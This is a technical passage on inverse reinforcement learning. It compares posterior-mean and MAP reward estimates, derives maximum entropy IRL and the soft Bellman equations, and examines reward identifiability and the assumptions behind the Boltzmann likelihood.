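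Choi and Kim give $x$ and $y$ Gaussian priors with variance 1, centred on the true values. The MAP estimate falls inside the region and leads to the correct policy. The posterior mean falls outside it, and its optimal policy takes $a_2$ in $s_1$. An agent that starts in $s_1$ then never leaves, and under the true reward it collects a discounted total of 1.0, compared with 2.14 for the demonstrator's policy. With a uniform prior, the policy for the posterior mean also takes $a_2$ in $s_2$, while the MAP estimate still gives the correct policy.

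The example favours the MAP estimate more than it seems to. Choi and Kim describe the prior mean as equal to the true reward, but they restrict both rewards to the range from 0 to 1. This restriction leaves the peak of the prior at the true reward but moves its mean to about $x = 0.47$ and $y = 0.54$, far outside the region, so only the MAP estimate starts from the right answer. The uniform prior has a similar problem, since it puts 87% of its probability outside the triangle. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prove that a uniform prior over rewards can make some policies more probable than others before any data arrive, because their regions differ in volume.

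The MAP estimate is also not especially accurate here. The recorded actions become more probable as $y$ rises and $x$ falls, so under the uniform prior the MAP estimate is the corner $x = 0$, $y = 1$. It gives the correct policy, but it assigns no reward to $s_1$, and its value for $y$ is just the prior's upper limit.

The mean falls outside the region because the Boltzmann likelihood allows for mistakes, so the posterior gives some weight to rewards outside it. Averaging only rewards inside the region could not produce a mean outside it, because the region is convex. If the learner knew that the demonstrator never errs, a uniform prior would lead to a uniform posterior over the triangle. Its mean would be about $x = 0.09$, $y = 0.67$, which is well inside the triangle, and the ratio of the two rewards would be 0.13, close to the true 0.1.

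Lazzati and Metelli prove a more general result of this kind. If the learner averages over a bounded set of rewards consistent with the demonstrator's policy, the optimal policy for the average is also optimal for the true reward in the original environment. This holds for both perfect and Boltzmann demonstrators, provided the learner has the right model of the demonstrator and knows its policy exactly. For a perfect demonstrator, the average in effect rewards imitation, since after rescaling it gives 1 for the demonstrated action in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there.

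### Finding the peak

Choi and Kim find the MAP estimate by gradient ascent on the posterior, so they need to know how action values change with the reward. The value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, and $Q^*$ is convex because it is the maximum of these values over all policies. Inside one reward optimality region, the same policy stays optimal and the slope of $Q^*$ is constant. The slope changes only at the boundaries, so $Q^*$ is differentiable almost everywhere. At a boundary, the algorithm can use the slope from either side.

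For the Boltzmann likelihood, the gradient is

$$\nabla_R \log P(D \mid R) = \beta \sum_i \Big( \nabla_R Q^*(s_i,a_i) - \sum_b \pi(b \mid s_i)\, \nabla_R Q^*(s_i,b) \Big)$$

where $\pi$ is the Boltzmann policy for the current reward. Each $\nabla_R Q^*(s,a)$ lists the expected discounted number of visits that follow from taking $a$ in $s$. A step uphill therefore raises the reward of places that the demonstrator's actions lead to more often than the model expects, and lowers it where they lead less often. The gradient of the log prior adds a second pull. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, it shrinks all the rewards towards zero.

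Computing these slopes requires solving the MDP and inverting a matrix, which would be slow to do at every step. Choi and Kim therefore store each optimal policy they find, with the inequalities that define its region. If the next reward satisfies a stored set of inequalities, the old policy is still optimal and the algorithm reuses its slopes. This made the method 1.5 to 4.2 times faster.

The action values are convex, but the log-likelihood subtracts one convex function from another, so the posterior may have several peaks and gradient ascent may stop at a lower one. Choi and Kim defend the method on the empirical grounds that the local peaks they find generally lie inside the reward optimality region and do better than the mean in practice.

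### Mean against MAP in gridworlds

Choi and Kim's main experiment used grids of 24×24 and 32×32 cells. The agent could move in four directions, but with probability 0.3 it moved in a random direction instead. Each grid was divided into square blocks whose cells shared a reward, so the learner had to infer one weight per block. Choi and Kim drew the true weights from a Gaussian centred on zero and gave the learner ten trajectories of 50 steps from an optimal policy. They averaged the results over ten such data sets.

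The table compares the posterior mean, computed by MCMC sampling, with the MAP estimate for the same prior and likelihood. Weight error is the distance between the true and learned weights. Value loss is how much less the learned policy earns than the demonstrator's policy under the true reward.

| Grid and number of weights | Prior | Weight error, mean | Weight error, MAP | Value loss, mean | Value loss, MAP |
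|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24×24, 36 | Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.83 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| 24×24, 144 | Gaussian | 1.36 | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 32×32, 64 | Gaussian | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 32×32, 256 | Gaussian | 1.71 | 1.62 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 24×24, 36 | Uniform | 3.27 | 4.45 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| 24×24, 144 | Uniform | 5.67 | 8.46 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 32×32, 64 | Uniform | 3.78 | 5.68 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| 32×32, 256 | Uniform | 7.89 | 10.50 | 2.24 | 1.34 |

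Choi and Kim conclude that MAP was "consistently better" on both measures. That is true for the Gaussian prior, the distribution they drew the weights from. With the uniform prior, MAP has the larger weight error in all four cases, and on the 32×32 grid with 64 weights it also has a much larger value loss.

The most striking result in MAP's favour, 0.16 against 2.21, is also the strangest, because on that grid the mean did worse with the correct prior than with the uniform one, and worse with 36 weights than with 144. Ten data sets may be too few, or the sampler may not have converged; Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis found that their results from the 2007 model depended heavily on where the sampler started.

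MAP's small but consistent lead in weight error under the Gaussian prior needs a similar explanation, because no estimate has a lower expected squared error than the posterior mean when the model is right and the computation is exact. Here the model was slightly wrong, because the likelihood assumed a Boltzmann policy while the demonstrator was optimal.

Weight error is a poor guide to the quality of a policy. Choi and Kim give the variance of the true weights as 0.1, so guessing zero for all 36 would produce an error of about 1.9. Under the uniform prior, both methods had larger errors than that, yet the MAP policy lost only 0.13 in value. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2014) stopped using the distance between rewards because two similar rewards can lead to completely different policies, and two distant ones to the same policy.

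That later paper repeated the comparison with 20 runs per setting, and MAP again had the lower value loss. However, the sampler ran for only 20,000 steps. If each step changes a single weight, as in PolicyWalk, that is about 140 proposals per weight for a 24×24 grid with 144 weights. The experiments therefore compare a gradient method with a sampler as much as they compare the MAP reward with the posterior mean.

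Which of the two explains the difference hardly matters to someone who needs an answer. The 2011 paper has no results for the posterior mean with 576 or 1,024 weights, while the gradient method handled both. In 2014 Choi and Kim applied that method to 1,861 taxi trips in San Francisco, on a road network with 20,518 segments.

### A car race

The 2011 paper's other experiment is better evidence for the MAP estimate, because it has only five weights, which should make sampling much easier. A car drives on a small racetrack with 3,150 states, each a combination of location and velocity. The weights are for reaching the goal, leaving the track, and driving on the track at zero, low or high speed. One demonstrator drives fast, with a weight of 1 for the goal, 0.1 for high speed and zero for the rest. The prior is Gaussian with variance 1, centred on 1 for the goal and on zero for the other weights.

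The posterior mean and the MAP estimate both overstated the demonstrator's weight on speed about threefold, at 0.32 and 0.29 respectively, and their other weights were also nearly the same. But their policies differed. The demonstrator reached the goal in 20.4 steps on average, the MAP policy in 24.8 and the posterior-mean policy in 33.0. The posterior-mean policy spent 22 steps at high speed on the track, compared with 16 for MAP and 12 for the demonstrator. It apparently delays finishing because its reward for speed is slightly higher relative to its reward for the goal. These differences are statistically significant. With a second demonstrator, who preferred to drive slowly, both estimates led to the demonstrator's policy.

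### Ng and Russell's algorithm as a MAP estimate

Ramachandran and Amir had already stated as a theorem that Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm returns the MAP estimate under a Laplacian prior when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully specified. They do not include a proof.

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the algorithm's objective as the total gap in value between the demonstrator's action and the alternatives, minus a penalty $\lambda \sum_s |R(s)|$. The Laplacian prior adds the same penalty to the log posterior when $\lambda = 1/(2\sigma)$.

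The likelihood fits less neatly. For a Boltzmann demonstrator with $k$ actions and a small $\beta$,

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) \approx -\log k + \frac{\beta}{k} \sum_b \big( Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b) \big)$$

and the sum is indeed the gap in value. With a larger $\beta$ the approximation fails. Once an action is almost certain, widening the gap barely raises its probability, whereas Ng and Russell's objective keeps growing. An exact match seems to require a likelihood that is exponential in the gap.

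Choi and Kim allow for this by replacing the likelihood with $\exp(\beta f(D;R))$, where $f$ can be any measure of how well a reward fits the data. To recover Ng and Russell's algorithm for sampled trajectories, they set $f$ to the demonstrator's estimated return minus the best possible return and use a uniform prior. The proof takes a few lines, because under a uniform prior the posterior peaks where $f$ is largest. The same construction covers several other algorithms, including MaxEnt IRL.

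Recasting an algorithm as a MAP estimate helps show what it assumes about rewards, but it gives little evidence that the assumptions are good, because nearly any algorithm that maximises something can be recast this way. When the demonstrator is optimal and the returns are known exactly, this $f$ is zero for every reward that explains the policy, including constant ones. All of these rewards are then MAP estimates, and choosing among them would require a more informative prior.

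Researchers also translate in the other direction, from a prior to a penalty. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) starts from a hand-specified reward and learns a correction to it from people's preferences between pairs of trajectories. A Gaussian prior centred on the hand-specified reward becomes a squared penalty on the correction, although the practical version keeps the correction small by other means.

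### What the peak leaves out

*Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) repeats Choi and Kim's argument against the posterior mean. But the mean is meant to maximize expected return over the posterior, which does not require the learner to agree with the demonstrator. If the demonstrator makes mistakes, a good learner should sometimes disagree. In the five-state chain the demonstrator made none, so disagreeing was harmful. If the learner has good reason to trust the demonstrator, a higher $\beta$ can represent that trust, and it moves the mean back into the region.

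A peak can also be a poor summary of a distribution. Suppose that a reward has a 20% probability of lying between 0 and 0.1 and an 80% probability of lying between 1 and 3, spread evenly within each range. The density is 2 in the narrow range and 0.4 in the wide one, so the MAP estimate is below 0.1, although the reward is four times as likely to be at least 1. This problem underlies Ramachandran and Amir's warning about posteriors with several peaks. The mean has a related weakness, since it can fall between two peaks on an improbable reward, but this does no harm to a learner whose only goal is to maximise expected return.

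The peak also depends on the scale used for the reward. Suppose a positive reward $r$ is written as $r = e^u$, and the posterior for $u$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The density of $u$ is highest at 0, which corresponds to $r = 1$, but the density of $r$ is highest at $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. The two densities describe the same beliefs but give different MAP estimates. Averaging $u$ and averaging $r$ also give different answers, but returns are sums of rewards, which is a reason to average $r$. There is no comparable reason to prefer one scale for finding the peak.

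This matters more when the reward is a complicated function of its parameters. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) infers both the reward and the demonstrator's beliefs about how the environment works, and reports a MAP estimate of the parameters of both. The paper says that standard methods could feasibly approximate the full posterior, so a point estimate was not the only option.

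A later comparison did not favour MAP. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) drew 200,000 samples from a posterior over rewards for each of five Atari games, then trained one policy on the mean reward and another on the MAP reward. Their likelihood uses rankings of demonstrations instead of individual actions, so sampling requires no planning and can run for much longer. The mean reward led to higher scores in Enduro (488 against 135), Seaquest (735 against 606) and Space Invaders (1,119 against 961). MAP scored higher in Beam Rider (5,870 against 5,505) and Breakout (393 against 391). Only the gaps in Enduro and Seaquest, both in favour of the mean, are large compared with the variation between games.

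## The case for maximum entropy

The posterior mean and the MAP estimate both depend on a prior over rewards, and it is often unclear which prior to use. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt IRL) doesn't need a prior. It finds the behaviour that matches the demonstrations on certain averages and assumes as little as possible about everything else, then obtains the reward from that calculation.

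### Matching averages

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to predict the routes of taxi drivers. They described each road segment by a vector of features $\phi(s,a)$, such as its speed limit and number of lanes, and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $\theta \cdot \phi(s,a)$. The feature counts of a policy are its expected discounted totals:

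$$F(\pi) = E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The expected return of the policy is then $\theta \cdot F(\pi)$. So a policy with the demonstrator's feature counts earns the same return as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng built an imitation method on this fact in 2004, but many policies can have the same counts, and they gave no rule for choosing among them.

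Suppose a driver can cross town by three routes, with 0, 1 and 2 km of motorway, and averages 1.5 km of motorway per trip. The driver might split the trips equally between the second and third routes, or take the third route 75% of the time and the first 25%. Both distributions fit the average, but each rules out one route, which the average alone doesn't justify. Ziebart and colleagues follow a principle proposed by the physicist Edwin Jaynes in 1957 and pick the distribution with the highest entropy, $-\sum p \log p$, among those that fit. Here the routes get probabilities of 11.6%, 26.8% and 61.6%. The entropy is 0.90, compared with 0.69 and 0.56 for the other two distributions.

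These probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta f}$, where $f$ is the length of motorway in kilometres and $\theta \approx 0.83$. Each extra kilometre of motorway multiplies a route's probability by 2.3, so $\theta$ behaves like a reward per kilometre.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, give a precise justification for assuming as little as possible. They score a prediction by its log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. They prove that the maximum entropy prediction has the smallest worst-case expected loss of any prediction over the behaviours that fit the feature counts. In the example, its expected loss is 0.90 whichever of these behaviours is the real one. A prediction that splits the trips between the second and third routes has an infinite loss if the driver ever takes the first.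 The guarantee is about predicting behaviour, and it is relative to the chosen features. If drivers also care about scenery and no feature measures it, the prediction does not account for it.

### How the constraints become a reward

For sequences of decisions, the problem is to maximise the entropy of the agent's choices while matching the demonstrated feature counts $\hat f$:

$$\max_\pi\; H(\pi) = E_\pi\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(\pi) = \hat f$$

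The standard way to handle such constraints is to give each one a multiplier, which acts as a price on violating it. With $\theta$ for the vector of multipliers, the function to maximise becomes

$$\Lambda(\pi,\theta) = H(\pi) + \theta \cdot \big(F(\pi) - \hat f\big) = E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(\theta \cdot \phi(s_t,a_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big)\Big] - \theta \cdot \hat f$$

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so it can be dropped. This leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning objective with reward $\theta \cdot \phi$, where the multipliers $\theta$ serve as reward weights, plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

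To find the best policy for a given $\theta$, we start with a single decision in which action $a$ is worth $q(a)$. We want the probabilities that maximise $\sum_a \pi(a)\,(q(a) - \log \pi(a))$ and sum to one. At the maximum, the derivatives with respect to each $\pi(a)$ are equal, so $\log \pi(a) = q(a) - c$ for some constant $c$. The probabilities sum to one only if $c = \log \sum_a \exp q(a)$. Since $q(a) - \log \pi(a)$ equals $c$ for every action, $c$ is the highest value the agent can achieve.

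At the last step of an episode, $q(a)$ is just the immediate reward. One step earlier, it also includes the discounted value of the state that comes next. Working backwards in this way gives the soft Bellman equations:

$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a) + \gamma E[V_{\text{soft}}(s')], \qquad V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)$$

and the policy

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) - V_{\text{soft}}(s)\big)$$

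The soft Bellman equations differ from the ordinary Bellman equation only in using a log-sum-exp instead of the maximum. If two actions have soft values of 2 and 1, the agent takes the better one 73% of the time, and the state is worth 2.31. Of this, 1.73 is expected reward and 0.58 is the entropy bonus. When episodes have no fixed end, the equations still have exactly one solution if $\gamma$ is below 1.

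It remains to find the weights. With the best policy for each $\theta$ inserted, the objective becomes

$$g(\theta) = E[V_{\text{soft}}(s_0)] - \theta \cdot \hat f$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state. The right weights minimise this function, whose gradient is $F(\pi_\theta) - \hat f$. Each step of gradient descent therefore moves the weights in the direction of the demonstrated feature counts minus the predicted ones:

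$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\big(\hat f - F(\pi_\theta)\big)$$

If the drivers use more motorway than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up. Each step requires a backward pass through the soft Bellman equations to get the policy, then a forward pass to compute how often that policy visits each state.

For the agent who went left at the fork four times out of five, matching the counts gives a reward difference of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, the same as the maximum-likelihood value found earlier. As before, if the agent always went left, no finite weight can match the counts. Ziebart and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every action has nonzero probability. They also suggest matching the counts only to within a small deviation, which amounts to penalizing large weights.

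This optimisation is convex, which is one of the method's main attractions. For a fixed policy, $\Lambda$ is linear in $\theta$, and $g$ is the maximum of these linear functions, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a poor local minimum. The 2010 paper treats the original constrained problem as convex too, but Gleave and Toyer write that in general it isn't. I think both can be right, because they use different variables.

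The feature counts are linear in the variables of the 2010 proof, which are the probabilities of whole sequences of choices. They would not be linear in the individual action probabilities, because the chance of reaching a late state depends on many of these multiplied together.

### The same gradient from maximum likelihood

A learner can also reach this update without mentioning entropy. Suppose it takes the policy $\pi_\theta$ as its model of the demonstrator and looks for the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. With actions at step $t$ weighted by $\gamma^t$, the average log-likelihood over the demonstrations is

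$$L(\theta) = E_D\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(Q_{\text{soft}}(s_t,a_t) - V_{\text{soft}}(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

Now replace $Q_{\text{soft}}$ by the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The value added at each step cancels the value subtracted at the following step, and only the first one survives:

$$L(\theta) = \theta \cdot \hat f - E[V_{\text{soft}}(s_0)] = -g(\theta)$$

Maximising the likelihood is therefore the same as minimising $g$, and the gradient is again $\hat f - F(\pi_\theta)$.

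Gleave and Toyer note that the cancellation requires the recorded next states to follow the transition law on average. This holds exactly in a deterministic environment but only approximately for a finite sample in a random one. They also note that when $\gamma$ is below 1, the weighting makes $L$ a pseudo-likelihood, an expression used in place of the exact probability of the data.

The likelihood view is useful because it still applies when the reward is a neural network instead of a weighted sum of features. The gradient of the network's output then replaces $\phi$. But there are no longer fixed feature counts to match, so the entropy argument no longer holds and convexity is no longer guaranteed. Gleave and Toyer defend the nonlinear version on the grounds that it seems to work well in practice.

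### Why the entropy has to be causal

The derivation above uses causal entropy, which measures only the randomness in the agent's choices given what it knows when it makes them. Information theorists had already used causal entropy to analyse communication channels with feedback, and the 2010 paper introduced the principle of maximising it. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues had maximised the entropy of whole trajectories. The two are the same in a deterministic environment, where the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. For random transitions, the 2008 method multiplies this exponential by the probability of each transition along the path, as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour.

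Gleave and Toyer show what can go wrong with a small example, RiskyPath. An agent can walk to a goal in two certain steps, or try a shortcut that leads to the goal half of the time and to a disaster the other half. The goal is worth 1 and the disaster −100. Suppose the agent receives each reward once, on arrival, without discounting. The 2008 formula gives the safe path a weight of $e \approx 2.72$. The shortcut gets $\tfrac12 e \approx 1.36$ for reaching the goal and $\tfrac12 e^{-100}$, practically zero, for the disaster. The model therefore predicts that the agent takes the shortcut a third of the time, although its expected return is −49.5. With discounting, the shortcut benefits from arriving a step earlier, and for $\gamma$ below about 0.31 the model assigns it the higher probability.

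The formula compares complete paths, so it treats a lucky path as one the agent could have selected with a penalty of $\log 2$. Making the disaster worse has almost no effect, since its weight is already close to zero. This harms inference as well as prediction, because a learner who watches an agent carefully avoid the shortcut can't explain this by lowering its estimate of the disaster's reward.

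Under causal entropy, the soft Bellman equation averages over the outcomes before taking the exponential. The shortcut then has a value of −49.5 and the safe path has a value of 1, so the probability of taking the shortcut falls to about $10^{-22}$.

### Economists' route to the same formula

Economists arrived at these equations from a different model of the agent. John Rust's 1987 work on dynamic discrete choice, which extended Daniel McFadden's 1973 model of one-off choices, assumes that people never randomise. In each state, the agent receives $r(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$ for action $a$, where $\varepsilon(a)$ is a temporary shock to its preferences, such as a sudden dislike of driving. The agent sees the shocks and takes the best action, but its choices look random to an observer who doesn't see the shocks.

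If the shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the observer sees action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$. The expected value of the best action, before the shocks are known, is exactly the log-sum-exp. Rawat and Rust show that the resulting equations for $Q$ and $V$ are the soft Bellman equations. The entropy bonus equals the average shock attached to the action that the agent chooses. In the example with values of 2 and 1, the agent gains 0.58 by responding to shocks that the observer can't see.

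This result helps anyone who finds the entropy bonus implausible as psychology, such as Rawat and Rust, who see no clear reason why people should care about the entropy of their own policy. But the economists also chose their assumptions partly for convenience. Normally distributed shocks would be at least as natural, but they yield no closed formula. Shocks that persist over time are more realistic still, but they make estimation much slower.

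### From Pittsburgh taxis to Google Maps

Supporters of MaxEnt IRL claim that it tolerates imperfect demonstrations, gives a unique prediction and scales to large problems. Ziebart and colleagues tested the first claim in 2010 on a simulated helicopter, using five deliberately noisy demonstrations of hovering. An older method, which searches for a cost function that makes the demonstrations optimal by a clear margin, produced a poor controller because no such function existed. The controller built from the maximum entropy costs did at least as well as the demonstrator. This was guaranteed in expectation because the true cost was a weighted sum of the quantities the method matched.

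The taxi study was the largest application of IRL in 2008. It used over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 drivers on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. On 7,403 test trips, the route predicted by the maximum entropy model shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one on average, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route and 75.3% for the margin method. The best version of a model built on ordinary action values, as in Bayesian IRL, reached 77.7%. The maximum entropy model's gains were modest but statistically significant.

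The Google Maps study is far larger, with 360 million parameters and 110 million trips. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) measured how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the traveller took. This share was 15.9% higher for driving and 24.1% higher for two-wheelers than under a baseline of predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns. These relative gains are the source of the often-quoted figure of 16–24% better routes. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%.

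It is tempting to credit maximum entropy with this result, but the winning method was a hybrid. It uses the soft Bellman equations for the next few steps and assumes that the traveller follows the single best route after that. Looking ten steps ahead gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than MaxEnt IRL, which also suffered from unstable training when rewards came close to zero. (Without discounting, a road network contains infinitely many looping paths, and their weights have a finite sum only if each segment costs enough.)

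The choice of method made little difference to accuracy. In nine test cities, pure MaxEnt IRL matched 50.1% of driving trips and the hybrid matched 50.3%. The form of the reward mattered more, since MaxEnt IRL with a simple linear reward matched only 45.2%. Nearly all of the 360 million parameters are adjustments to individual road segments, and some correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the model learned to offset a penalty on a road that the data wrongly marked as private. So the study is strong evidence that learning rewards from behaviour works at scale, but weaker evidence for the entropy principle or for reading the parameters as preferences.

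### A unique behaviour is not a unique reward

The maximum entropy policy is unique, but the reward that explains it usually isn't, unless the features are restrictive enough to exclude the alternatives. For any policy $\pi$, the reward $r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$ fits and requires no planning. The exponentials of these rewards sum to one over the actions in every state, so $V_{\text{soft}}$ is zero everywhere, $Q_{\text{soft}}$ equals $r$, and the resulting policy is $\pi$.

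This reward only restates the behaviour. Because it exists, the model with an unrestricted reward can fit any policy that gives every action some probability, so a perfect fit in one environment is no evidence that people choose in the way the model assumes. The reward $\log \pi$ can also arise in practice. Adversarial IRL, a popular neural method, trains one network to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from those of a learned policy. Gleave and Toyer show that if the training converges and the network's form is unrestricted, its reward is exactly the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy.

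Comparing policies does not always require identifying the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan et al., 2025) proves that every reward that fits the observed policy gives the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transition law and discount factor stay the same. This holds because potential shaping shifts the value of a state by the same amount whatever the agent does. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses the same property to compare policies.

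Rewards that fit the observed behaviour equally well can make different predictions when the environment changes. Suppose that after each episode of a serial, a reader continues with probability 0.8 and otherwise quits for good, with $\gamma = 0.9$. If quitting is worth 0, the soft Bellman equations give a reward of −0.06 for reading an episode, so the reader continues mainly for the sake of later episodes. If the publisher then announces that the next episode is the last, the probability of reading it drops to 48% under this reward, but stays at 80% under the reward $\log \pi$, which fits the original data just as well.

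To choose among such rewards, van der Laan and colleagues require the user to fix the average reward in each state under some reference policy. Setting the reward of one action to zero, as in the example, is a special case. A classifier first estimates the demonstrator's policy $\pi$ from the recorded choices. Standard regression methods then solve a linear Bellman equation for the reference policy, with $\log \pi$ minus the fixed average as its reward, and the solution gives the one reward that satisfies the requirement. This avoids solving a new planning problem for each candidate reward. In their experiments, the method recovered rewards more accurately than an earlier one that relies on a single reference action, and it remained accurate as the number of actions grew.

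Other recent estimators need similar assumptions. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serialised fiction. It estimates rewards from the text of the chapters and assumes that leaving has a known payoff of zero. GLADIUS, a 2025 method by Kang and colleagues, uses two neural networks to avoid estimating the transition law, but it also requires an action with a known reward in each state.

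Rawat and Rust call this kind of assumption "far from innocuous". If quitting the serial were really worth 0.5 instead of 0, the same data would imply a 37% chance of reading the final episode, and no one could detect the mistake from the original choices. Sometimes other data can supply the missing number. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest that in medicine, the user could measure the average reward in each state from records of patients' outcomes under standard care, instead of assuming it.

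## Exponentiated action values as a likelihood

The posterior mean and the MAP estimate both rely on the Boltzmann policy as a model of the demonstrator. Written out in full, it is

$$\pi(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a;R))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta Q^*(s,b;R))}$$

Ramachandran and Amir wanted better actions to be more likely, with the difference growing as the learner trusts the demonstrator more. They chose an exponential, one of many formulas with these properties, because it is "easy to reason with".

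The choice of likelihood matters because demonstrations affect the posterior only through it. The formula gives the true probability of the recorded actions if the learner includes the sum in the denominator, computes $Q^*$ for the reward it is evaluating, and is right about how the demonstrator chooses. If the learner drops the sum or replaces $Q^*$ with another function, the result is a pseudo-likelihood. If the demonstrator chooses by some other rule, the formula is an exact likelihood for the wrong model, and so a pseudo-likelihood in a looser sense.

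### Where the exponential comes from

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the formula from a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires that the relative probability of two actions depend only on the difference between their values, whatever else is available. Suppose there are three actions, and a gap of 1 separates the first from the second and the second from the third. If a gap of 1 doubles the odds, the first action must be four times as likely as the third, so a gap of 2 quadruples the odds. In general, the function $\psi$ that turns gaps into odds has to satisfy

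$$\psi(d_1 + d_2) = \psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2)$$

If better actions are always more likely, the only solutions are $\psi(d) = \exp(\beta d)$ with $\beta > 0$. With only two actions, the condition imposes no restriction, so a curve based on the normal distribution would also satisfy it.

This derivation helps because it replaces a vague question about exponentials with a testable condition. Pitis suggests adding or removing an action and checking whether the odds between two others change. But Pitis addresses how an agent should choose, whereas inverse reinforcement learning requires a description of how people do choose.

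The condition fails when some actions are near-duplicates. Pitis's example is a language model choosing among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The Boltzmann policy gives the paraphrases 91% of the probability and the distinct response 9%. A learner that uses this policy to infer rewards from choices makes the opposite mistake and undervalues the paraphrases. Suppose a person considers the two messages equally good and sends each half of the time, dividing the first evenly among its ten paraphrases. The distinct response is then ten times as frequent as any single paraphrase, so with $\beta = 1$ the learner concludes that it is better by $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. Economists deal with this by grouping similar actions and modelling the choice of a group separately from the choice within it, but the learner has to know the groups.

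### What the formula assumes about the demonstrator

Multiplying the probabilities of the individual choices assumes that the choices are independent given the reward. If a driver avoids a road on fifty trips because he wrongly believes it is closed, that one mistake enters the likelihood as fifty separate pieces of evidence that he dislikes the road.

The likelihood also requires that the demonstrator has finished learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a demonstrator that is still learning. At each step it follows a Boltzmann policy for its current estimate of the action values, and this estimate approaches the true values over time. Its early choices partly reflect what it had not yet learned, so using the final values in the likelihood for every choice means treating its early errors as evidence of its preferences.

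*Showing versus Doing* restricts the formula to someone who is simply doing a task, not demonstrating it to an observer. A teacher might take a detour to make the goal obvious, and someone applying the formula would interpret the detour as a preference or a mistake.

The formula also requires errors to be rarer when they lose the demonstrator more value. Suppose a demonstrator presses the wrong one of two buttons 5% of the time, whatever the consequences. After nineteen correct choices and one error, the best-fitting gap between the buttons' action values with $\beta = 1$ is $\log 19 \approx 2.9$. The learner gets this estimate whether the true gap is 0.1 or 10, so the estimate contains no information about the true gap.

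Using a single $\beta$ for all states causes a similar problem. Suppose the better action is worth 1 more than the alternative in every state, but the demonstrator has $\beta = 3$ in familiar states and 0.3 in unfamiliar ones. A learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ everywhere will estimate value gaps of 3 and 0.3. It cannot distinguish a state in which the demonstrator is confused from one in which the actions have similar values.

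$Q^*$ depends on a transition law and a discount factor as well as the reward. The learner has to use the ones the demonstrator planned with, which may differ from the real transition law and the learner's own discount factor.

### A normaliser that depends on the reward

Ramachandran and Amir write the likelihood of a record of $n$ choices as $\frac{1}{Z}\exp\big(\beta \sum_i Q^*(s_i,a_i;R)\big)$ and describe $Z$ as the appropriate normalising constant. In the posterior they merge $Z$ into another constant, and they argue that any constant cancels because their sampler compares the densities of two rewards. The overall probability of the data, $P(D)$, does cancel, but $Z$ is a sum of exponentiated action values that changes with the reward, so it need not cancel.

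The consequences are easiest to see by adding a number $c$ to the reward of every state. This leaves all behaviour the same and raises every action value by $c/(1-\gamma)$. Without the normaliser, the weight of the reward is therefore multiplied by

$$\exp\Big(\frac{\beta n c}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

With $\beta = 1$, five recorded choices, $c = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this is $e^5 \approx 148$. So the formula makes the second reward 148 times as plausible as the first, although no behaviour could distinguish them.

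Under a uniform prior, the unnormalised posterior is highest when every state has the maximum reward $R_{\max}$, whatever the demonstrator did, because raising a state's reward never lowers an action value. This reward is constant, so it explains nothing about the demonstrator's behaviour. A Gaussian prior limits the bias towards high rewards but does not remove it. With ten states, a prior standard deviation of 1 for each and the numbers above, the posterior mean of the average reward is 5, about 16 times the average's prior standard deviation.

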